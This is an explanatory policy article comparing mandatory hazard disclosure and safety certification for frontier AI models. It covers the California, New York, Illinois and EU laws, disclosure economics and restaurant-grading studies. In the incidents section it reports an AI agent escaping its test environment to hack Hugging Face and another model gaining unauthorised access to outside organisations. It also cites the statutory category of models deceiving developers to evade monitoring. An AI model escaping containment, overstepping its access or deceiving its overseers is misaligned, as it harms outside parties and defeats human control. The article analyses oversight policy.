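# Mandatory Hazard Disclosure and Private Safety Certification for Frontier AI Models

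## What is the choice between disclosure and certification?

Mandatory hazard disclosure and private safety certification are two ways for a government to limit the dangers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A disclosure law requires the company that builds a model to reveal what it knows about how the model could do serious harm. Under a certification scheme, an independent body examines the model or the company and formally decides whether it meets a safety standard, much as product laboratories do for electrical goods.

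Both approaches start from the fact that the developer knows more about a model's dangers than any customer, insurer or official, because it trains the model, runs the first tests and can look inside it. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely shows the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

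Much of the harm would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used AI at all. They have no contract with the developer and no business to take elsewhere, so market pressure protects them poorly. The developer earns the revenue from an early release but, unless a court makes it pay, bears only part of the loss if the release goes wrong. According to Brundage and colleagues, this conflict of interest puts pressure on safety staff inside the company to narrow their tests or sign off early so that the product can ship on time. It also distorts competition, because a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less.

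A developer can overlook a danger in its own model even if it knows the model better than anyone else, and disclosure covers only what the developer has found. Outside testers sometimes find more. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both identified problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

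### A model that finds software flaws

A hypothetical developer, Calder, has annual revenue of a billion dollars and has just finished training a new model. Three weeks before the planned release, its security team gives the model the source code of some widely used programs and asks it to look for exploitable flaws. The model finds serious, unreported flaws, including some in software that hospitals and water utilities run, and writes working attack code for several of the flaws.

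Nobody outside Calder knows about the finding. It is partly good news, because the same skill would help the software's owners repair it, and customers would pay well for that. Calder has trained the model to refuse requests for attack code, but the team is unsure how long it would keep refusing a determined user. The company could release the model on schedule with these safeguards, give it to defenders first, or wait.

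In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House then considered a government review of such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

### Terms

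The California and Illinois laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, shows that the count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that place OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 above this threshold. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as Calder did.

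Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier models by capability, as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This reflects a model's danger more closely than a count of training operations does, since a more efficient training method can give a smaller model the same abilities. But a company can estimate the count before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply.

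A hazard is a property of a model that could lead to serious harm. The skill Calder's team discovered is one, and a tendency to deceive the developer would be another. The risk from a hazard depends on who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. Calder's model poses less danger on a guarded server than it would if millions of people could use it, although that could change if someone stole the model.

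The statutes use the narrower term "catastrophic risk". In California and Illinois, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs every step and uses Calder's model only for help, the harm may well fall outside the definition, however large it is.

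An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, as in the trial with the source code. An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. An auditor at Calder might check that the team ran the trial it describes, that it tested the version now going on sale, and that managers followed the company's own rules for a bad result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. An auditor could find that a company told the truth and followed its procedures even though its model was dangerous.

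Certification is a formal finding by an outside body that a product or developer meets a standard. One example is the safety mark that Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, grants to a toaster. A licence is a government's permission to sell or release something that would otherwise be illegal to sell or release. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. If the law forbids release without a private certificate, the certificate has the same effect as a licence.

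OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, raised practical objections. Licensing would need a dedicated agency, criteria for who qualifies and standards for testing before sale, which would take months if not years to set up. The burden could also concentrate the market in a handful of rich companies. The brief adds that many of these objections apply to disclosure and auditing too.

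### Who judges

Under a disclosure rule, a developer publishes information about its model and leaves readers to judge it. Calder would report that its model is good at finding software flaws, summarise its tests and safeguards, and release the model. Hospitals might then hurry to repair their systems, customers might ask for more detail, and an official might open an inquiry. A government can therefore require disclosure while experts still disagree about how much hacking skill is too much. If one reader misjudges the risk, the others can still reach their own conclusions.

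Disclosure is hard for its recipients to rely on. A hospital's computer manager gets a document that takes specialist knowledge to interpret, and Calder may have removed sensitive passages from it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that public transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential.

Under certification, an outside verifier would receive the model, the test records and the confidential details, compare Calder's safeguards with a written standard and decide whether the model passes. The hospital's manager would need to know only the result. But somebody must first write an adequate standard, and everyone who relies on the result is exposed to the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier misses the hazard, the certificate may do more harm than saying nothing would, because people who trust it will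 take fewer precautions.

| | Disclosure | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | The public reads the developer's safety plan and a summary of its tests, minus secrets; the government receives incident reports | The verifier sees confidential material; the public learns the verdict and perhaps a summary |
| Who judges | Each reader: customers, researchers, journalists, officials | The verifier, against a written standard |
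| Who pays | The developer pays for its tests and reports; readers bear the cost of analysing them | Usually the developer, through a fee to the verifier |
| What follows from a bad result | Nothing automatic: the developer may still release the model, and the legal penalties are for hiding or misstating what it must publish | The developer fixes the problem and tries again, or goes without the certificate; how much that hurts depends on what the law, customers and insurers make of it |

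A government can use both disclosure and certification, and each makes the other more useful. An auditor who checks only the claims a company chooses to make will achieve little if the company claims only to have thought about safety. A disclosure law forces developers to make statements worth checking. The auditor can then confirm that the statements are true and that the company had good reason for its redactions. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat disclosure as the foundation for audits, and add that neither is much use without a meaningful standard and an incentive to follow it.

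Audits can support either disclosure or certification. If the auditor only publishes detailed findings, readers are better informed but still have to judge the model's safety for themselves. If a law or a large customer requires a passing result, the auditor decides whether the model is safe enough. Legislators therefore have to settle who makes the final judgement and what depends on it.

### California's SB 1047 and what followed

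California's legislators first tried to do most of this in a single law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) (SB 1047) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer had to be able to shut the model down completely and had to publish a safety protocol with secrets redacted. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This would have included harm from a model that only gave precise instructions for such an attack. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026, an outside auditor with access to the unredacted documents would have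 checked compliance every year.

The most demanding provision barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer judged the risk first, without needing an official's approval as it would under a licence, and the state's Attorney General could sue afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million line, that is about $10 million or $30 million. Calder's managers would have had to decide whether a strong hacking skill behind uncertain safeguards was an unreasonable risk, knowing that a judge might later disagree.

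Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the bill's many opponents in Silicon Valley. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Bustamante's chronology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

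In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that it would have imposed strict rules on harmless uses of a large model while exempting a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". His point about small models is fair, but it applies equally to SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differ more in the duties they impose. SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. A California State Assembly analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

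*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested in the month of the veto, came out between the two laws. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more and outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers help to check them. In 2025 legislators acted on the call for more publishing but mostly left out the outside checks. According to CSIS, a duty to hire an outside evaluator was added to SB 53 in July of that year and removed before the final text, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, lost a similar duty after fierce opposition. Outside verification returned in 2026. Illinois enacted its audit duty in July. In September California adopted SB 813, a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, which are private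 bodies that assess AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). CSIS concludes from the state bills that the most burdensome proposals fail while those close to existing industry practice become law. Illinois fits that pattern only in part, since its legislators kept the requirement that California and New York had dropped the year before.

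## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had enacted disclosure duties for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays part of its law until 2028. The EU's AI Act has imposed these duties on developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

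The state laws share one "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS sees an emerging consensus, across these laws and bills from other states, that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks.

All these laws combine three duties that are easy to confuse. A developer must describe the safety procedures it follows for every model, report what it has learned about a particular model's hazards when it releases that model, and report serious incidents. A developer can do one of these well and another badly. A hospital that reads an excellent account of a developer's procedures still doesn't know what the newest model can do. Even a frank report at release can't cover a theft that happens six months later.

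### Safety procedures

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten topics the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts), since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

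The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.

The major developers had published frameworks voluntarily before 2026, as California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, but not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. Companies could also drop a promise when it became inconvenient. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

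Holding a company to its own framework is different from setting a safety standard. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that can attack power grids until outside testers have tried for a month to defeat its safeguards. A second developer promises only that a committee will consider any such ability before release. If both build equally dangerous models and release them after a week, only the first has broken the law. A safety standard would set the same minimum for both, as SB 1047 tried to do with its ban on unreasonable risk.

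The best argument for this approach is that a company can update its framework as testing improves, whereas a statute based on today's best guess might need amending within months. But the approach makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer has reason to strike out numbers and deadlines. A developer can also weaken its rules when a model fails to meet them, and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish the change before releasing the model.

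New York's final text allows slightly less vagueness than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the framework duties in the two states identical, and the ten topics do match, but the wording differs. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A framework with little detail might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

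New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication duties by regulation. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks or share more information after an incident. California's legislators would have to pass a new law to add such duties.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not impose the framework duty until 1 January 2028. California already requires the same document, so the delay probably makes little practical difference to the public.

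New York and Illinois also require large developers to register by filing a statement of their business names, addresses, contact people and major owners. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Neither statute makes safety a condition of filing, although the requirement resembles a licence.

### The hazards of a particular model

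A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In all three states, even developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must disclose basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company, though readers learn little about the model's dangers from these.

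Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must state how much outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format to make the developer's claims easier to verify.

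The statutes don't prescribe specific tests. A large developer summarises the assessments that its own framework calls for, so if the framework omits a danger, the report can omit it too, without a false statement in either document. The developer may also publish the report when it releases the model, so readers may get no advance warning.

A transparency report is due only when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't count, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer's own engineers could therefore use a powerful new model for months before the public learned anything about its hazards.

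A large developer must send state officials a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer can change the schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Officials see more than the public, but they still depend on the developer's account and have no automatic right to the underlying test results.

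All three states let a developer redact parts of what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Allowing redactions is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could teach criminals to do the same. But the developer decides what to remove, and no official has to approve it. The trade secret exception is the easiest to apply too broadly, because a company can argue that its testing methods are commercially valuable. From 2028, the auditors that Illinois requires will be able to read the unredacted versions.

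The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This rule makes the summaries much more useful because, although a developer can choose a narrow test, it can't lawfully report that a model passed a test it failed.

### Incidents

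The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

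This is a narrow list. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until somebody was hurt. Officials would hear of it too late to help limit the damage. The same California bill uses a wider definition in its chapter on whistleblower protection, which also counts a theft that leads only to property damage or loss.

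California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The starting point matters as well as the length, because a company in California might spend weeks investigating before it accepted that it had "discovered" an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

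A developer may know little about an event after three days, and officials could receive mistaken reports. The laws therefore require only a short initial report with the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. The developer can amend it later.

Incident reports are confidential, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The public will get a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so officials may have to leave out a good deal to avoid identifying those companies.

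Officials can also learn of hazards from employees. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. California courts can award attorney's fees to employees who win a retaliation case, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's amended act has no whistleblower section of its own.

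Only a state's Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions for failing to do so. The sums are modest for a large company. Calder, which has revenue of $1 billion a year, takes in $1 million in less than nine hours.

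### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials a larger role. It covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and puts extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it does not exempt companies with low revenue.

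According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of these models, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in the state laws. A developer in California meets its obligations if it keeps to its framework and describes a danger honestly, but in the EU it must also reduce the danger.

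The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

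The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, contains versions of all three duties, but most of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework. By the time it releases a model, it normally also submits a report on the model's capabilities, the risk assessment and the safeguards. It publishes summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive details. The public could therefore get less information in the EU than in California, even though officials get more.

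The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the developer must report it within five days even if nobody has been injured.

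Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Calder, 3 percent would be $30 million, which is 30 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

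The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

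The hardest case so far involves two incidents from the summer of 2026, described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). In November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

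Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers don't apply while a developer experiments with an unreleased model, even if the model breaks into another company's computers. The opposing argument is that an agent attacking outsiders is no longer confined to research. The state laws avoid this problem because they expressly cover internal use. But an escape that injures nobody counts as an incident under these laws only if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model has also deceived its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

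*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The EU can therefore enforce its disclosure duties, but how far those duties apply before a model's release is still disputed. Its ability to check what it receives is also in doubt. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

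| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
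| Safety procedures | Public framework | Public framework, described "in detail" | Public framework | Framework to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Model hazards | Public summary at release | Public summary at release | Public, machine-readable summary at release | Report to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Confidential reports | Internal-use risks and incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use risks and incidents, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Internal-use risks and incidents, to the state emergency agency, with incidents also going to the Attorney General | Framework, model report and incidents, to the AI Office |
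| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | As in California | As in California | Sensitive details in public summaries |
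| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The higher of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

### What Calder must disclose under SB 53

Calder is three weeks from releasing a model that can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and its security team doesn't fully trust the safeguards. All of SB 53's duties apply to the company.

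Calder's framework is already on its website. Suppose it promises that outside testers will spend ten days trying to defeat the safeguards of any model with this ability. Calder has time to run that test and still release the model on schedule. If it skips the test, it violates SB 53 even if the model never harms anyone. If the framework promises only that managers will review the security team's results, one meeting may be enough to comply.

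By release day, Calder must publish its transparency report, with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A frank summary would disclose that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and that the company is unsure how well the safeguards would hold. Calder's lawyers might suggest leaving this out, on the grounds that the model wrote attack code in the trial at the team's request but didn't launch an attack, so the finding falls outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Whether the finding belongs in the report would then depend on what the framework requires Calder to assess and on whether the model could carry out an attack alone. But Calder can't announce that its safeguards are reliable when its own team doubts it. That would probably be a misleading statement, and Calder would struggle to show that it had acted in good faith.

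Calder may black out the names of the vulnerable programs, the details of the flaws and any method that got past the model's refusals. It must say that it has removed security information, explain why, and keep the original for five years.

The state may learn very little about the discovery, which isn't a critical safety incident and so isn't subject to the 15-day deadline. If Calder's engineers already use the model at work and the company has assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, it must include the assessment in its next confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services. If Calder cancels the release, it never has to publish a transparency report on the model, and that summary could be the only official record of what the team found.

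If a criminal used the released model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, it is unclear whether Calder would have to file an incident report. The criminal would have controlled the model throughout, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't require Calder to hand over its raw test results or reveal that its staff disagreed about the release. Calder also doesn't have to warn the hospitals and water utilities, or the makers of the flawed software, who could repair it.

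## When does disclosing a hazard reduce it?

The premise of disclosure laws is that once a danger is public, the company responsible will reduce it or other people will protect themselves. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when this happens. One of their first results was that a company with good news about its product will disclose it without being required to by law.

### Why a seller might disclose without a law

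Suppose five companies sell heaters that look identical. A completely safe heater would be worth $100 to a buyer. Faults in the five heaters will cost the average buyer $0, $20, $40, $60 and $80 in injuries, and each company knows its own figure. Buyers know the five figures but can't tell which belongs to which company. If nobody publishes test results, buyers expect the average harm of $40 and pay $60 for any heater.

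This is less than the companies with the two safest heaters would get if buyers knew the truth ($100 and $80), so both publish their results. Buyers then know that a company that hasn't published has one of the three worst heaters. They offer it less, which gives the company with the best of those three a reason to publish too.

| Harm from the silent companies' heaters | Harm buyers expect | Price buyers offer | Who gains by publishing |
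|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $20, $40, $60, $80 | $40 | $60 | The companies at $0 and $20 |
| $40, $60, $80 | $60 | $40 | The company at $40, whose heater is worth $60 |
| $60, $80 | $70 | $30 | The company at $60, whose heater is worth $40 |
| $80 | $80 | $20 | Nobody |

In the end only the company with the most dangerous heater stays silent, so buyers can infer from its silence that its heater is the most dangerous. Economists call this unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that this happens even with a monopolist. If a seller states that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer does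 best to treat anything missing with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then does best to reveal everything.

A law against lying would be enough if buyers could always check every statement at no cost, sellers always knew the truth, and buyers always drew the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom also found that when a customer can absorb only some of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that condenses a hundred tests into a two-page summary can likewise choose the most favourable results.

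Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Restaurant inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, test the theory outside the laboratory. Since October 2011, county health inspectors have asked each restaurant manager, before a routine inspection, whether to post the resulting letter grade online. The county publishes the detailed findings either way, so customers can work out a missing grade with some effort. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade, while the theory predicts nearly all would. Of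 the restaurants that declined, 49 percent would have earned an A, so a customer who assumed the worst of them would often have been wrong. Among A restaurants, those with better online reviews and inspection histories were less likely to take part, perhaps because their managers felt no need to prove their quality.

### When the harm falls on strangers

Suppose instead that a faulty heater leaks fumes into a neighbour's flat, and the neighbour has no practical way to sue. A buyer who cares only about himself now values all five heaters at $100. The company with the safest heater can't charge more by publishing its results, so if publishing costs even a dollar, all five companies stay silent. Their silence doesn't lower the price, because the risk to neighbours doesn't affect what these buyers will pay.

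A law that forces the five companies to publish may not help much either. Buyers who learn that one heater does $80 of harm to the neighbours still pay $100 for it. If that heater is also cheaper to make, its maker earns the highest profit. Publication reduces the harm only if it reaches someone willing and able to prevent it, such as a neighbour who can seal the wall or an official who can ban the heater.

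Many of the worst hazards of frontier models fall on people other than the developer's customers. Calder's customers lose little if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, and some would pay extra for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Other hazards fall on the customers themselves. A model that deceives its users or leaks their data is a worse product, so a developer whose model does neither has a reason to prove it. Market pressure should therefore lead developers to disclose more about a model's reliability than about its usefulness to criminals.

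### The advantage of not knowing

The heater companies knew how dangerous their products were, but the companies modeled in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) have to pay to find out. Buyers can't tell a company that found bad news from one that never looked, so a company with bad news can stay silent, and unraveling stops early.

Suppose a sixth company hasn't tested its heater, which is equally likely to do the buyer no harm or $80 of harm. Few companies in its position run tests, so buyers pay about $60 for a heater without published results. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and charge $100, or withhold a bad one and still charge $60. Its revenue with a test would average $80, so it would pay up to $20 for the test.

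Now suppose the law requires the company to publish whatever it learns. Good news still brings $100, but bad news brings only $20, for an average of $60. The company would get the same $60 without testing, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

In the full model, a test is still worth something to the company under mandatory disclosure, because knowing its product's harm lets it choose a better price. If π(h) is the profit when buyers expect harm h, the test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), which is the average profit with the test minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. This is always less than the test is worth under voluntary disclosure, and it can be well below what the test is worth to society. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the company's gain is half the social gain.

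Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers all the information companies have, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to gather more information and publish more good news. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple test for which effect is larger.

Their model covers harm to buyers. If the harm falls on people other than buyers, a good test result earns the company nothing in the market, but a bad result that it must publish could bring lawsuits, official inquiries and hostile news stories. The company may then be better off not testing, even if the test is free.

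A duty to disclose should therefore come with a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly control how much companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. California's SB 53 partly imposes a duty to test, since a large developer must follow its published plan for assessing catastrophic risk, but the developer writes the plan. EU law requires developers to assess systemic risks, which leaves them less room to avoid learning about those risks.

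Frontier developers have other reasons to test. Calder would probably have measured its model's skill at finding flaws anyway, because customers will pay for that skill. It has much less commercial reason to hire a team to spend two months trying to defeat its safeguards, since the most likely finding is a weakness that it would then have to disclose. A disclosure duty on its own is most likely to discourage these safeguard tests, which are also the ones the public most needs. Strict liability can encourage them, because a company that must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, wants to know how much it could owe.

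### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, the best evidence that disclosure improves safety came from restaurant kitchens. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded with an ordinance that, from January 1998, required restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

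*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display. By its estimate, the cards raised scores by about five percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about five percent more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

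The third result made the study famous, and officials in many other places cited it when they introduced their own grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with hospital records for 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999. The longer series revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which hit Southern California, peaked around 1994 and was already fading when the grades appeared. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch.

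Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades. In 1998 its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 percent, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people, while the rate in Los Angeles fell by about 20 percent, from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same apparent effect there.

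Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell sharply compared with central and northern California but not with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to the neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the benefit would have had to reach ten counties at full strength within three months, before inspectors could have graded most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles.

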